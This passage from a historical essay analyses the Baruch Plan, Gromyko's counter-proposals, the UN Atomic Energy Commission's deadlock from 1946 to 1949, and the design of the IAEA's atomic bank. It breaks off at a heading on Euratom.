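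Under the consultants' rule, any mine that the Authority did not run was illegal. If companies could run licensed mines, an inspector who found one would have to check its licence and make sure that all its ore reached the Authority. An unlicensed mine would still have been a clear violation, but nobody could see from outside that a licensed company was hiding a tenth of its output. Catching it would take the kind of accounting and questioning that the consultants distrusted. Baruch repeated their argument that visible operation by anyone but the Authority would be an "unambiguous danger signal", but this holds only where the Authority is the sole lawful operator.

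Baruch was somewhat clearer than the consultants about bombs. He said the United States was ready to destroy the weapon if the world joined in a pact to that end. He did not offer the Authority a stockpile, and Wu reports that the consultants had not envisaged one either. Instead, he offered it the American know-how and the sole right to study atomic explosives, so it would have known how to build bombs without having any.

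### Five offences and twelve months

Baruch asked governments to fix penalties for five offences:

1. possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
2. illegally possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb;
3. seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or had licensed;
4. wilfully interfering with the Authority's activities;
5. setting up or running a dangerous project without a licence from the Authority, or in breach of one.

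Only the first offence requires a bomb, and the fourth could be as small as keeping a survey team out of a valley. Baruch left the severity of the penalty for each offence to the governments that would sign the treaty, but asked that punishment be as immediate and certain as possible. He also suggested that the United Nations could punish individuals, on the principles the Allies were then applying to German leaders at Nuremberg.

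He also did not say who would decide whether an offence had taken place. In July the American delegation partly answered this in a memorandum. The Security Council would decide the response to serious violations, which included all five offences. The Authority would decide lesser matters, and the Council could enforce those decisions by a procedural vote, which could not be vetoed.

Zaidi and Dafoe include atomic attack among the possible punishments. Baruch did not mention it, and nobody would have had a bomb to use once governments had disposed of theirs. During the drafting of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, one member of the group described a more likely sequence, which Wu retells. The ruler of an imaginary country, Ruritania, sends soldiers to seize a plant and begins to remove the denaturants from its fuel, needing about a year to make a bomb. When the other members of the Authority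 get no satisfactory answer about their missing inspectors, they go to war with conventional weapons, and their planes attack the plant first.

Baruch based his case for speed on the same interval. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but under the plan the basic knowledge would spread and the Authority would build plants in several countries. He estimated that a government that seized one of these plants might have a bomb in 12 months, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret, though presumably no nation would start a war with only one bomb. In the earlier policy discussions he had put the warning time at no more than "3 months to a year", a figure whose origin Wu finds unclear.

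The consultants estimated that it would take a year or more to make enough weapons to influence a war, while Baruch estimated the time to a first bomb, so the two figures are compatible. Both imply that the plan would let a government with an Authority plant on its soil cheat faster, because it would not have to build its own.

Baruch told the Commission that speed was imperative because "the bomb does not wait upon debate", but he confused delay with obstruction. The Security Council can debate and vote within days, while assembling an army takes longer. By April 1946 the US Army had discharged nearly seven million people, and it would have needed months to rebuild and ship a large force. If time is short, governments need to agree on the penalty in advance and keep forces ready to carry it out. Abolishing the veto addresses a different problem, a permanent member that would still vote no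 after a year of debate.

### What the United States would give up, and when

The speech set out the American side of the bargain in roughly this order:

1. During the talks, the United States would share the information that delegates needed to understand its proposals.
2. Once governments had ratified the treaty and created the Authority, the United States and the others would give the Authority the information it needed for its work.
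3. As one of its first tasks, the Authority would gather complete information on the world's uranium and thorium and bring the supplies under its dominion.
4. The United States would yield national control of its atomic activities as each stage required.
5. When the whole system was operating effectively and the penalties were in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority its full know-how.

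Baruch gave no dates. He said that the charter should either fix the stages or provide a means of moving from one to the next.

As in the consultants' plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open up its uranium near the start, while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage. Washington could have withdrawn after the third step and lost little, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". The conditions on the last step strengthened this veto. The United States would give up its bombs only when an "adequate" system was fully effective, and Baruch made the whole offer subject to American constitutional processes. He did not say who would judge whether the system was adequate, so Washington could have kept judging it inadequate.

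Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, compared the plan to a card game. He wrote that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium, while the United States had bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and bases covering half the globe. In his view, Washington was asking Moscow to show both cards, and would then decide whether to keep playing. A survey could also do irreversible harm, because it would show an attacker where the mines and plants were. Zaidi and Dafoe list aiding a preventive attack among the risks of inspection for the Soviet Union.

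The card game comparison slightly understates what the Americans would have shown, since the information they released at the start might also have helped a rival. The staged sequence predated Baruch's appointment. In the spring, Bush, Conant and Groves had pressed the consultants to add stages to their report. Bush argued that the United States had sent its army home while the Soviet Union had kept its own, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviets stronger. Groves wanted explicit stages, to show "where the American people would come out if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". The consultants thought it bad tactics to write distrust of other nations into the plan, but they agreed because somebody else would otherwise have written the section.

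Baruch kept this imbalance. Truman wrote to him in July that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm. In October Baruch publicly asked why America alone should disarm first as a gesture of good will. Gromyko, the Soviet representative, had already proposed destroying the bombs first.

The hidden veto would have been weaker if an outside body had judged when each stage was complete. The UNAEC majority later recommended that the Commission itself make that judgment. But the Americans never specified at which stage they would give up their bombs, so even an impartial judge would have had no agreed test to apply.

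### The argument over the veto

Baruch told the Commission, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", and stressed that he meant atomic matters only. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he wanted a simple majority to decide, though he did not specify a majority in the speech. Time's *Faces to the Sun* describes warm approval in the room and a largely favourable American press. Delegates privately criticised the veto clause as "unrealistic".

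The clause reversed American policy. During the Charter negotiations, American experts had looked for a way to override a single permanent member's veto. They failed, Wu explains, because the administration would not allow anyone to order American forces into action without its consent. Baruch did not say whether a majority could now give such an order. The American delegation argued that the exemption left the Charter's principle intact, since governments would accept it freely when they signed the atomic treaty.

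Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Wallace thought that the clause removing the veto achieved nothing. They reasoned that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would break down too, and nobody would wait for the Security Council's permission to act. In September 1946 Wallace argued publicly that the other signatories would be free to do whatever they felt necessary, including declaring war. Once governments had ratified the treaty, he wrote, "the question of veto becomes meaningless". Zaidi and Dafoe largely agree, because the only real sanction would have been the threat of war.

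The critics were right about the case that worried Washington most, a Soviet seizure of a plant. A different voting rule would not have added any troops to the forces against the Soviet Union. The United States and Britain would have had to decide whether to fight, and they could have made that decision without the Council. A majority vote could not have made an unwilling government send its army.

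The critics' argument is weaker in law. The Charter forbids members to use force against one another except with the Council's authority or in self-defence, a right that Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". A government that seized a plant on its own soil would not have attacked anyone. The other parties could have treated the agreement as broken, cut off supplies and resumed their own bomb programmes, but they would have had no clear right to bomb the plant. The American delegation noticed this difficulty and suggested in its July memorandum that the treaty might define an armed attack to include certain preliminary steps. If governments had accepted such a definition, the critics' argument would have been nearly complete, and Baruch could have had much of what he wanted without changing the veto.

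Baruch himself argued that a state that gives up its weapons needs "more than words to reassure it", and that it would be a deception to promise punishment under a rule that let the offender block it. His argument is strongest when the offender is not itself a great power. Suppose that an ally of the Soviet Union had seized a plant. With the veto in place, the Soviet Union could have stopped the Council from imposing sanctions, and governments that wanted to act would have had to do so on their own authority. Without the veto, the Council could have legally required every member of the United Nations, including hesitant ones, to cut off trade. An offender with no friend among the permanent members would have faced punishment under either rule.

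The Soviet Union also had reason to fear a majority. Without the veto, a country needed five of the Council's eleven votes, including its own, to block a decision. In 1946 the Soviet Union could count on only two, its own and Poland's. Nic Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos whom Summerscales interviewed, says the Soviets believed that the United States had an unfair advantage in the Council. The physicist D. V. Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling organisation to be in reality "probably… American". The Commission did little to prove him wrong in December, when it adopted the American recommendation against the veto by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946).

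Wallace's point applies only to punishment. A veto over the Authority's routine work would have done far more damage. A permanent member could have blocked a survey of its own territory, or kept a new type of reactor off the list of dangerous activities, and the other governments would have had no warning to act on. In July the American delegation proposed that the Authority alone make and carry out administrative decisions. This proposal mattered more to the plan than the voting rule for sanctions, but it received much less attention. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official whose history Wu cites, thought the quarrel over the veto had allowed the Soviet Union to oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". He considered the powers of the control body a far less sensitive subject.

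Baruch refused to change his position on the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that he had oversold the issue to the American public and left himself little room for compromise. Even Byrnes disagreed with him about how much to emphasise it, according to Time's *Atomic Diplomacy*.

### Baruch's motives

Zaidi and Dafoe think Baruch probably changed the plan because he wanted to be seen as its author, to reduce the risk to the United States if the Soviet Union reneged, and perhaps to keep private companies independent. Truman later recalled Baruch's need for "public recognition". Wu also mentions growing American mistrust of the Soviet Union, which had used its veto often in the Council's first months.

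The harshest view is that Baruch meant the Soviet Union to refuse. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Shane Maddock, who claims that Baruch designed the plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". Some testimony supports this. Oppenheimer called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", and Lewis says it was widely accepted at the time that the Soviets would reject inspectors and sanctions they could not veto. But Zaidi and Dafoe also report that Baruch and his colleagues thought the plan was the best the United States could offer. They preferred no agreement to a weaker one, and thought that without an agreement the United States would stay ahead in atomic weapons for decades.

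This shows that Baruch expected a refusal and could live with it, but not that he wrote the terms to produce one. He had pressed Byrnes for penalties in private, where he had no public to impress, and kept pressing after Acheson and Lilienthal told him penalties would not work. If he had wanted only a propaganda victory, he could have presented the popular Acheson-Lilienthal Report unchanged and waited for Stalin to turn away the inspectors. The evidence is consistent with Baruch believing in his terms and not much minding whether the Soviet Union accepted them.

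The US government also had reasons not to mind the plan's failure. Truman lost interest in international control around the middle of 1946, as he came to see concessions to Moscow as useless. By January 1947, according to Bechhoefer, the United States had demobilised so far that Soviet acceptance of the plan would have left the country "naked". Baruch resigned soon after the Commission's vote, telling Truman that he had fulfilled his task, although there was no treaty and the Security Council had yet to take up the veto.

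## The Soviet counter-proposal and the failure of the talks, 1946 to 1949

On 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch presented his plan, the Soviet representative on the UNAEC, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would outlaw atomic weapons and leave every mine and plant under national control. The Commission argued over the two plans for three years. The American and Soviet governments both made small concessions, but neither gave way on who should disarm first.

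### Gromyko's draft convention

Gromyko went over his terms again two years later, at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). Each government that joined the convention would promise

- never to use atomic weapons in any circumstances;
- to prohibit making and storing them;
- to destroy all its stocks, finished or unfinished, within three months of the convention's entry into force.

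Gromyko's draft made any breach a most serious crime against humanity and gave each government six months to write severe penalties into its law. The National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that week, adds that any country could have signed, whether or not it belonged to the United Nations. Gromyko also wanted the Commission to study the exchange of scientific information and the control of peaceful uses, but his draft provided for no inspectors.

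Under the Soviet plan, governments would have kept ownership, custody and operational control of their uranium and plants. They would have given up only the bombs and the right to use them.

The penalties were weak for a similar reason. A national law could punish an engineer who sold plutonium or an officer who hid a bomb from his superiors, but a government that built bombs in secret would be unlikely to prosecute itself. According to *Soviet's Proposal*, a New Zealand press report on Papers Past, Gromyko defended national punishment in late July as a matter of sovereignty. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied with a list of weapons bans that had failed, including the old prohibition on poisoning wells.

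On 31 July Gromyko told the other delegates that they had misunderstood him. Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control* reports him as saying that the Security Council could also act against violators and impose sanctions if necessary. But he insisted on keeping the veto, so a permanent member could have blocked action against itself or a friend. He also said that only cooperation among nations, not inspection, could guarantee peace. The American consultants had been nearly as doubtful about inspection, and had therefore concluded that an international body should own the plants.

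Gromyko had two better arguments. At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) he pointed out that governments had already agreed to ban the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons. He argued that atomic bombs were worse for civilians, so a ban on them should be easier to justify. In 1948 he addressed the objection that somebody might break the ban. He said that the same was true of every treaty, and governments signed treaties anyway.

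The gas precedent gives Gromyko's convention less support than it appears to. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war but let governments keep it. The main European powers held large stocks throughout the Second World War and did not use them on the battlefield, partly because they expected retaliation in kind. Gromyko's convention would have abolished stocks of atomic weapons, and with them the fear of retaliation. His second argument does not account for how much a violation harms the other parties. A country that breaks a trade agreement does its partners limited harm, while a few hidden bombs could decide a war against countries that had destroyed theirs.

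### Who would disarm first

Gromyko argued that the only possible purpose of control was to enforce a ban, so governments should agree on the ban before they designed the controls. He told the UN Security Council in February 1947 that a complete system of control would take a long time to work out, and that the Americans would keep their bombs until then. He was willing to keep discussing inspection after the ban was in force. The Americans wanted the ban and the controls in a single treaty, because a ban that nobody could check would favour whoever cheated.

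If Gromyko's convention had come into force on 1 January 1947, the United States would have had no bombs by 1 April. The Soviet Union, which had none to destroy, could have gone on building reactors and separating plutonium, since the convention forbade only weapons, and no foreigner would have had the right to inspect this work. Under the American plan, foreign surveyors would have mapped the Soviet uranium deposits by a comparable point, while the United States still had its bombs.

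The Soviet sequence of steps would have required the United States to give up less than Baruch implied. Oak Ridge and Hanford would have stayed open, and Gromyko's draft did not clearly cover fissile material not yet made into weapons. The American stockpile was still small, and engineers could have rebuilt it in months. The Soviet Union, by contrast, could not have taken back the information disclosed by a survey of its uranium.

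But the United States had sent its soldiers home, so even months without bombs looked dangerous to its government. Washington saw Soviet troops as a threat in Europe, as OSTI explains, and would not give up its deterrent without adequate controls.

In principle the two sides could have traded smaller steps. For instance, the United States might have stopped making fissile material on the day a survey in the Soviet Union began, and dismantled its bombs when an international staff took over the first Soviet reactor. Each side would then have had something to withhold if the other stopped. Neither Baruch nor Gromyko offered such a schedule.

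### The scientists, Bikini and Molotov

Gromyko was outnumbered from the start. In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, the American ambassador, Smith (1946), noted a Soviet press report that Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, China and Mexico had announced their approval of Baruch's proposals at the same meeting on 19 June.

A small sub-committee under the Australian delegate began looking for common ground on 1 July. Hours earlier the United States had exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and it exploded a second underwater there later that month. The US Navy had planned the tests before anyone wrote the American plan, mainly to learn how warships would withstand the bomb, and foreign observers attended. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, took the tests as proof that the United States was not serious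 about atomic disarmament. The United States broke no promise by testing, since Baruch's stages left it free to go on improving its bombs.

On 24 July Gromyko told the Commission's main committee that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals, either as a whole or in part. A week later the committee set the political questions aside and asked its scientists whether effective control was possible. The scientists met almost daily in August, and on 26 September the scientific committee unanimously adopted their report, which found no "basis in the available scientific facts" for thinking effective control technically impossible. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) reprints it in full.

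The Soviet scientist voted in favour, with the reservation that the committee's information was limited and incomplete, so most of its conclusions were hypothetical. The reservation was fair. Wu notes that a basic source for the committee was the Smyth report, the account of the bomb project that the US government published in August 1945 after removing whatever might help a rival. The scientists had also kept to technical questions. They did not say whether control was politically possible or recommend a particular system, so delegates who disagreed about ownership could all sign.

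In October the main committee began examining the atomic industry from the mines to the reactors, asking at each stage how material might go missing. These talks were making slow progress when Soviet foreign minister Molotov condemned the Baruch Plan in the General Assembly on 29 October as a device for keeping the American monopoly. He warned that one side's atomic bombs might be met with "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else" from the other.

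David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, uses Molotov's cables to Stalin to trace the Soviet side of this episode in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020). On 12 October Skobeltsyn, the delegation's scientific adviser, complained to Molotov and to Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the bomb project, that the Soviet side was conducting a "passive defense" and seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 7 November Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for not addressing control, and he suggested adding permanent control with special inspection bodies under the Security Council. Stalin agreed two days later, commenting only that inspection of general arms reductions should be separate because it would be temporary.

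The cables show that the Soviet Union accepted the word "inspection" because Molotov wanted to answer a criticism that was hurting him in New York. They contain no sign that anyone in Moscow worked out what an inspector would be allowed to see.

On 14 December the General Assembly unanimously passed a resolution on reducing armaments that used much of Molotov's wording. Both sides later claimed that it supported their position. It called for conventions to create a system of control and inspection, "these conventions to include the prohibition" of atomic weapons, which put the ban inside the control treaty, as the Americans wanted. It also placed the system "within the framework of the Security Council", as Molotov wanted. Gromyko quoted it for years as an order to ban the bomb at once, though it contained no such order.

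### The vote of 30 December 1946

On 5 December Baruch asked the Commission to put the main American demands into its report to the Security Council, due by the end of the year. Gromyko sent Baruch's text to the foreign ministry in Moscow on 16 December (*Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946). The next day he stopped taking part in the discussion, saying that he needed more time to study the text. Baruch pressed on, and on 20 December the Commission approved the principles of his text and told its working committee to write them into the report.

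The working committee agreed on everything except the veto, and its chairman recorded that members had not agreed on the words "by veto or otherwise". Other delegates had been looking for a phrase that would abolish the veto over punishment without using the word "veto". The committee left the disputed clauses to the full Commission.

The UNAEC voted ten to none for the report at 3:27 p.m. on 30 December 1946, according to that day's dispatch by the reporter Kihss, who was there. The Commission decided by simple majority, without a veto, so the Soviet abstention could not block the report. Some later accounts get the body or the date wrong. nuremberg.media's *Baruch Plan on Nuclear Arms Control Presented to UN* (2021) describes the Security Council declining to approve the plan that month. Carnegie Endowment (2005) correctly names the UNAEC but, like OSTI, gives the date as 31 December, which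 is the date on the report and on the letter that sent it to the Council.

Gromyko made a concession during that meeting, calling it "indisputable" that inspection bodies should work under their own rules and take majority decisions "in appropriate cases". This removed part of the difficulty over the veto, although he did not say which cases were appropriate. Kihss concluded, too hopefully, that the veto over punishment was the only major item still in dispute. But in February Gromyko told the Security Council that the most important parts of the American proposals contradicted the Charter and the December resolution and aimed at a monopoly for one country.

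The ten governments had also agreed to less than the headlines suggested. The Commission said in its report that it still had to study the control agency's powers, organisation, finances, staff and relation to the United Nations, as well as the transition to full control.

### Two plans in 1947

The Security Council began discussing the report in February 1947 and in March asked the Commission to try again. On 11 June the Soviet Union offered a fuller plan, under which an international commission would inspect atomic plants. In September the majority adopted a second report, which turned Baruch's principles into detailed proposals. The Soviet Union voted against it and Poland abstained.

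| Question | Soviet proposals, June 1947 | Majority plan, September 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| Title to uranium, thorium and fissile material | Governments | The agency, in trust for the member states, once the ore leaves the ground |
| Title to enrichment plants and plutonium reactors | Governments | The agency |
| Operational control of those plants | Governments | The agency |
| Custody of the site | Host government | Agency staff inside, host government all around |
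| Amount of production | Each government decides | National quotas fixed by the treaty |
| Checks | Periodic inspection, and special investigations on suspicion | Agency staff in the dangerous plants, with licences and inspection elsewhere |
| Punishment | Security Council, with the veto | No veto for violators |
| Ban on bombs | A separate convention, signed first | Part of one treaty, carried out in stages |

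A trustee legally owns property but must use it for someone else's benefit, under rules the trustee cannot change. Giving the agency title in trust was meant to reassure governments that its directors could not dispose of the world's uranium as they pleased. The treaty quotas had a similar purpose. If the agency could decide freely how much fuel to make and where, a majority of its members could deprive a rival's power industry of fuel. The quotas would prevent that and also keep any one country from accumulating plants that it might later seize.

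Fixed quotas would have required governments to predict in 1947 how much atomic power each country would need, before anyone had built an atomic power station. If the forecast proved wrong, they would have had to renegotiate the treaty, and the countries that benefited from the old quotas would have been in no hurry to agree.

Neither device reassured the Soviet Union. Gromyko called the American scheme "a sort of international trust", meaning a cartel in which American monopolies would command as they saw fit. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of translated Soviet documents, includes a November 1948 draft directive to the Soviet delegation that describes quotas as useless unless governments first prohibit the weapons.

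The Soviet proposals of June 1947 went well beyond the draft of 1946. Inspectors would visit mines and plants, check accounts, measure stocks and ask for explanations. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French chemist who worked with the Commission, later asked in the title of an article whether the proposals were a forerunner of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both leave the plants with governments and rely on inspectors to catch diversion.

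The majority saw this as the arrangement that the Acheson-Lilienthal Report had rejected, in which a government could lawfully hold everything short of the bomb. Inspectors would visit periodically and would need a reason to suspect something before they could carry out a special investigation. The proposals would have given other governments more information about Soviet atomic work than they had, but not much time to act on it.

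### Deadlock, and the Soviet bomb

In its third report, in May 1948, the Commission admitted a stalemate, and the majority supported an American proposal to suspend its work. Dmitri Manuilsky of Soviet Ukraine objected at the UN Security Council in June. Nine of the Council's eleven members then supported an American resolution to approve the majority's findings, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. Some writers misdate this veto to December 1946.

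On 4 November 1948 the General Assembly, where no country had a veto, endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6. The vote was not binding, because the Assembly can only recommend. The Soviet Union had meanwhile changed its position on sequence. It now proposed that governments sign two conventions, one banning atomic weapons and one on control, and bring both into force at the same time. In practice this differed only a little from its 1946 position, because the Americans would still have disarmed long before the inspectors were ready. A country can dismantle bombs in weeks, but an inspectorate needs years to recruit staff, survey deposits and learn how each plant works.

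The Assembly asked the Commission to resume its work and the leading powers to consult in private. On 29 July 1949 the Commission's chairman wrote to the UN Security Council that further debate was pointless until those powers found some basis for agreement. On 29 August the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Wu's chronology dates the test to 23 September, the day Truman announced it.

The Soviet test ended the American monopoly but hardly changed the debate at the UN. In November 1949 the Soviet delegation was still asking the General Assembly for a ban, and an opponent still answered that the proposal had no effective means of enforcement. Wu dates the suspension of the talks to that month. The private consultations continued until January 1950, when the Soviet delegate walked out in a dispute over who should represent China. The General Assembly dissolved the UNAEC in January 1952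 and gave its work to a new Disarmament Commission.

### What Stalin wanted

Zaidi and Dafoe note that historians have written comparatively little on the Soviet side, so any account of Stalin's motives rests on fewer documents than accounts of the American side do. The best evidence of his motives is the work of his engineers. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. The first Soviet reactor, in Moscow, began a chain reaction on 25 December 1946, five days before the UNAEC vote. The first reactor for making plutonium in quantity started up in the Urals in June 1948, the month of the Soviet veto.

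Holloway thinks that Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. On this view, it made sense to criticise the Baruch Plan and propose an alternative that looked as reasonable as possible, whether or not anyone in Moscow thought agreement possible or desirable. This fits the cables of late 1946, in which Stalin and Molotov take great care over wording and never discuss slowing the bomb project.

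Forty years later, Gromyko said that "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". The quotation comes from a 2009 book by his son, and Gromyko may have tidied his memories in old age. But he had no obvious reason to invent the claim, since it makes his years of speeches about prohibition look insincere. He added that Stalin well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either, which leaves open what Stalin would have done if he had thought that Truman would.

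### Could the talks have succeeded?

The American terms deserve much of the blame they have received, because they let Washington decide when to give up its bombs and set no date. Congress made matters worse in the summer of 1946 by passing the Atomic Energy Act. As Wu describes it, the Act forbade the exchange of information on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Wu suspects that this made other governments doubt American sincerity, though the Act also said that a ratified international agreement would override it. She faults American policymakers for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed.

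The shifts in the Soviet position give some support to the view that a better offer might have won further concessions. Moscow proposed no inspectors in June 1946, but under criticism it accepted them in principle that November, described their duties in June 1947 and, in 1948, dropped its demand that a ban on atomic weapons come before controls. None of these moves, however, required the Soviet Union to stop building reactors or to let foreigners run them, and Stalin could have kept to the June 1947 proposals while stockpiling every ingredient of a bomb.

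Foreign access was a separate problem for the Soviet Union, a closed country where surveyors would have seen far more than uranium. But secrecy does not seem to have been the only obstacle, because Moscow offered some inspection while consistently refusing foreign ownership and management. Americans might have refused them too. A treaty would have needed two-thirds of the Senate to accept an international staff in charge of Oak Ridge and Hanford, and the Senate never had to vote on one.

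General mistrust is harder to assess because it underlies all the other explanations. Partners who trusted each other would not have cared much who went first. Relations got worse as the United States promised aid to governments resisting communism in March 1947, the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948, and the Western allies founded NATO in April 1949. But both governments had taken their positions by June 1946, so the later crises can explain why nobody revisited those positions, but not why they were so far apart to begin with. Zaidi and Dafoe trace the growth of mistrust back to early 1945.

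Historians weigh these causes differently. Maddock, who considers the plan a propaganda ploy, holds Washington responsible. Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither government was prepared to take the risks the other required. Holloway's evidence points towards Stalin. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes and removing one would probably not have saved the talks. They caution, however, that such verdicts rest on a single case and that one large shock might have changed the outcome.

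A better American offer would have been the most direct test of who was responsible for the failure of the talks. If Washington had named a date for ending bomb production and tied it to a particular Soviet step, a refusal would have counted heavily against Stalin, and a serious counter-offer would have counted against Baruch. The months after the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949 provide weaker evidence. If the American monopoly had been the main obstacle, the Soviet position should have softened once the monopoly ended. It did not soften in the few months before the talks ended, but Washington made no new offer either, and on 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue.

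The answer also depends on the type of agreement. International ownership would have required Stalin to hand over his reactors before they had produced a bomb, and nothing in the Soviet record suggests that he would have done so on any terms. The Soviet Union proposed a ban with periodic inspection and might well have signed one, but the United States turned it down. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether Stalin would have kept his word with a plutonium reactor running in the Urals. An order to the bomb project making its work depend on the outcome of the talks could settle the point, but Holloway cites none.

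## Eisenhower's atomic bank and Euratom's legal ownership of fissile material

By December 1953 the United States had carried out 42 nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union had exploded a device involving thermonuclear reactions. Neither government was going to hand its nuclear plants over to an international owner. On 8 December President Eisenhower proposed a more limited plan to the UN General Assembly in *Atoms for Peace* (1953). The governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, would each give some uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to an international atomic energy agency. The agency would guard the material and use it for peaceful purposes, especially generating electricity in regions short of power. Eisenhower called the store a bank and promised that scientists could make it "essentially immune to surprise seizure", though he did not say how.

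Eisenhower's bank avoided the dispute over inspection that had held up the talks of the 1940s. The agency could weigh the material it received without knowing how much each government had kept, so no foreigner would need to survey Soviet territory. But the plan did not limit production. If each side gave the bank 100 kilograms and made another 1,000 the next year, both stockpiles would still grow. Eisenhower hoped the bank would "begin to diminish" the destructive power of the stockpiles, but he admitted that the first contributions would be small.

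Fischer writes in *Looking back*, a retrospective on the agency's first thirty years, that the bank was chiefly intended to reverse the arms race by drawing down both stockpiles until neither side could launch a surprise knock-out blow. The American government was less clear about this at the time. In May 1954 Secretary of State Dulles told Molotov in a note that the proposal was not intended to control atomic weapons.

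### What the IAEA could hold

Seventy states signed the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on 26 October 1956, and it came into force in July 1957. On paper, the Statute kept much of Eisenhower's proposed bank. Members may offer fissile material to the agency, and a Board of Governors drawn from the member states decides how to use it. Contributors cannot require the agency to keep their material separate or use it for a particular project. The agency may acquire plants and stores, and it must spread its stocks so that no country or region holds a large amount, a smaller version of the strategic balance proposed in 1946.

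The contributor, however, may keep the material in its own stores until another member needs it, and may store it with the agency only if the agency agrees. The agency can call in for itself only what it "really" needs for its own operations and research. The negotiators added the word "really" on Soviet insistence. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), who had both advised the American negotiators, concluded in *Atoms for Peace* that the agency would act as a bank only for material that a supplier chose to store with it, and otherwise as a clearing house.

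The Statute leaves open whether a contributor sells its material to the agency or leases it. Bechhoefer and Stein approved of this because they thought the legal form hardly mattered as long as recipients accepted safeguards. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop recipients from building bombs, but safeguards on recipients do nothing to disarm the contributors. The United States could still take back material stored in an American vault, whether the material had been sold or leased.

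The agency would also have had trouble finding a safe place to store fissile material. Bechhoefer and Stein thought its headquarters in Vienna unsuitable and suggested an island, where the staff could dump the material into the sea in an emergency.

The strongest power that the Statute keeps from the 1946 proposals is over plutonium. When a country processes used fuel from a project under agency safeguards, it may keep the plutonium it needs for research or for reactors that it has already built or begun, but the agency may require it to deposit the rest. If a country separated 100 kilograms and could use only 10, the agency could require it to deposit the other 90. The country would keep its claim to the deposit. If it later began a reactor that needed 40 kilograms, it could ask for 40 back, and the agency would have to return them promptly, still under safeguards.

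India led the opposition to this power at the conference on the Statute. An earlier draft had given the agency almost unrestricted control over the plutonium, and India feared that the Board could permanently decide, on political grounds, how much fuel a poorer country could have. The compromise let countries keep material they could use for peaceful purposes and reclaim what they had deposited. This conceded little at the time, because almost no country could yet use plutonium peacefully, so nearly all of it would still have gone to the agency.

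The agency has never used the power. Between 1978 and 1982 a group of experts from member states tried to design an international plutonium store based on it, but could not agree on one. The only thing the agency has run that resembles the store Eisenhower described is a fuel bank it set up in the 2010s.

### Why the agency became an inspector

Members offered the agency little fissile material for a bank. The United States offered 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 kilograms of fissile material and Britain 20. Washington also promised to match all other members' contributions up to July 1960, which on these offers would have added only 70 kilograms. The IAEA now estimates that 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, is roughly enough for one bomb. By that measure the American offer was enough for about 200 bombs, when the American arsenal already held several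 thousand.

Countries that wanted fuel could also get better terms from the United States than from the agency. By early 1957 Washington had negotiated 41 agreements with 39 countries. These generally promised supplies for at least five years, while pledges to the agency initially ran for one, which Bechhoefer and Stein called somewhat unrealistic for a power station. Washington also paid its partners for the plutonium in their used fuel, which lowered their fuel costs. The agency could not do the same because it had no profitable use for plutonium. Bechhoefer and Stein warned that countries might end up arranging practically all feasible projects without the agency.

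Suppliers had more reason to share inspection than to share fuel. They worried that rivals would compete by selling fuel with fewer conditions, and some customers preferred international inspectors to American ones. The Statute therefore allows the agency to inspect projects under other governments' agreements if the parties ask. Thailand proposed extending this to any of a country's own nuclear activities, again at that country's request, and the conference agreed. Once the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliged its members without nuclear weapons to accept such inspection, the agency was checking large quantities of material that it had never owned, supplied or stored.

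The Soviet Union was slow to accept inspection. In 1954 it objected that power reactors make plutonium, and it repeated Gromyko's earlier demand that governments ban atomic weapons first. By 1956 it accepted the safeguards articles, with some complaints about sovereignty. The inspections applied only to countries that received help or asked for them, so they did not threaten Soviet plants.

The Board can cut off assistance to a country that breaks the rules, ask it to return the material and report it to the Security Council. As Bechhoefer and Stein pointed out, recovering the material requires the cooperation of the country that misused it, and any of the five permanent members can veto action by the Council. The consultants of 1946 had rejected inspection of national plants for much the same reason.

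### Euratom: ownership without possession

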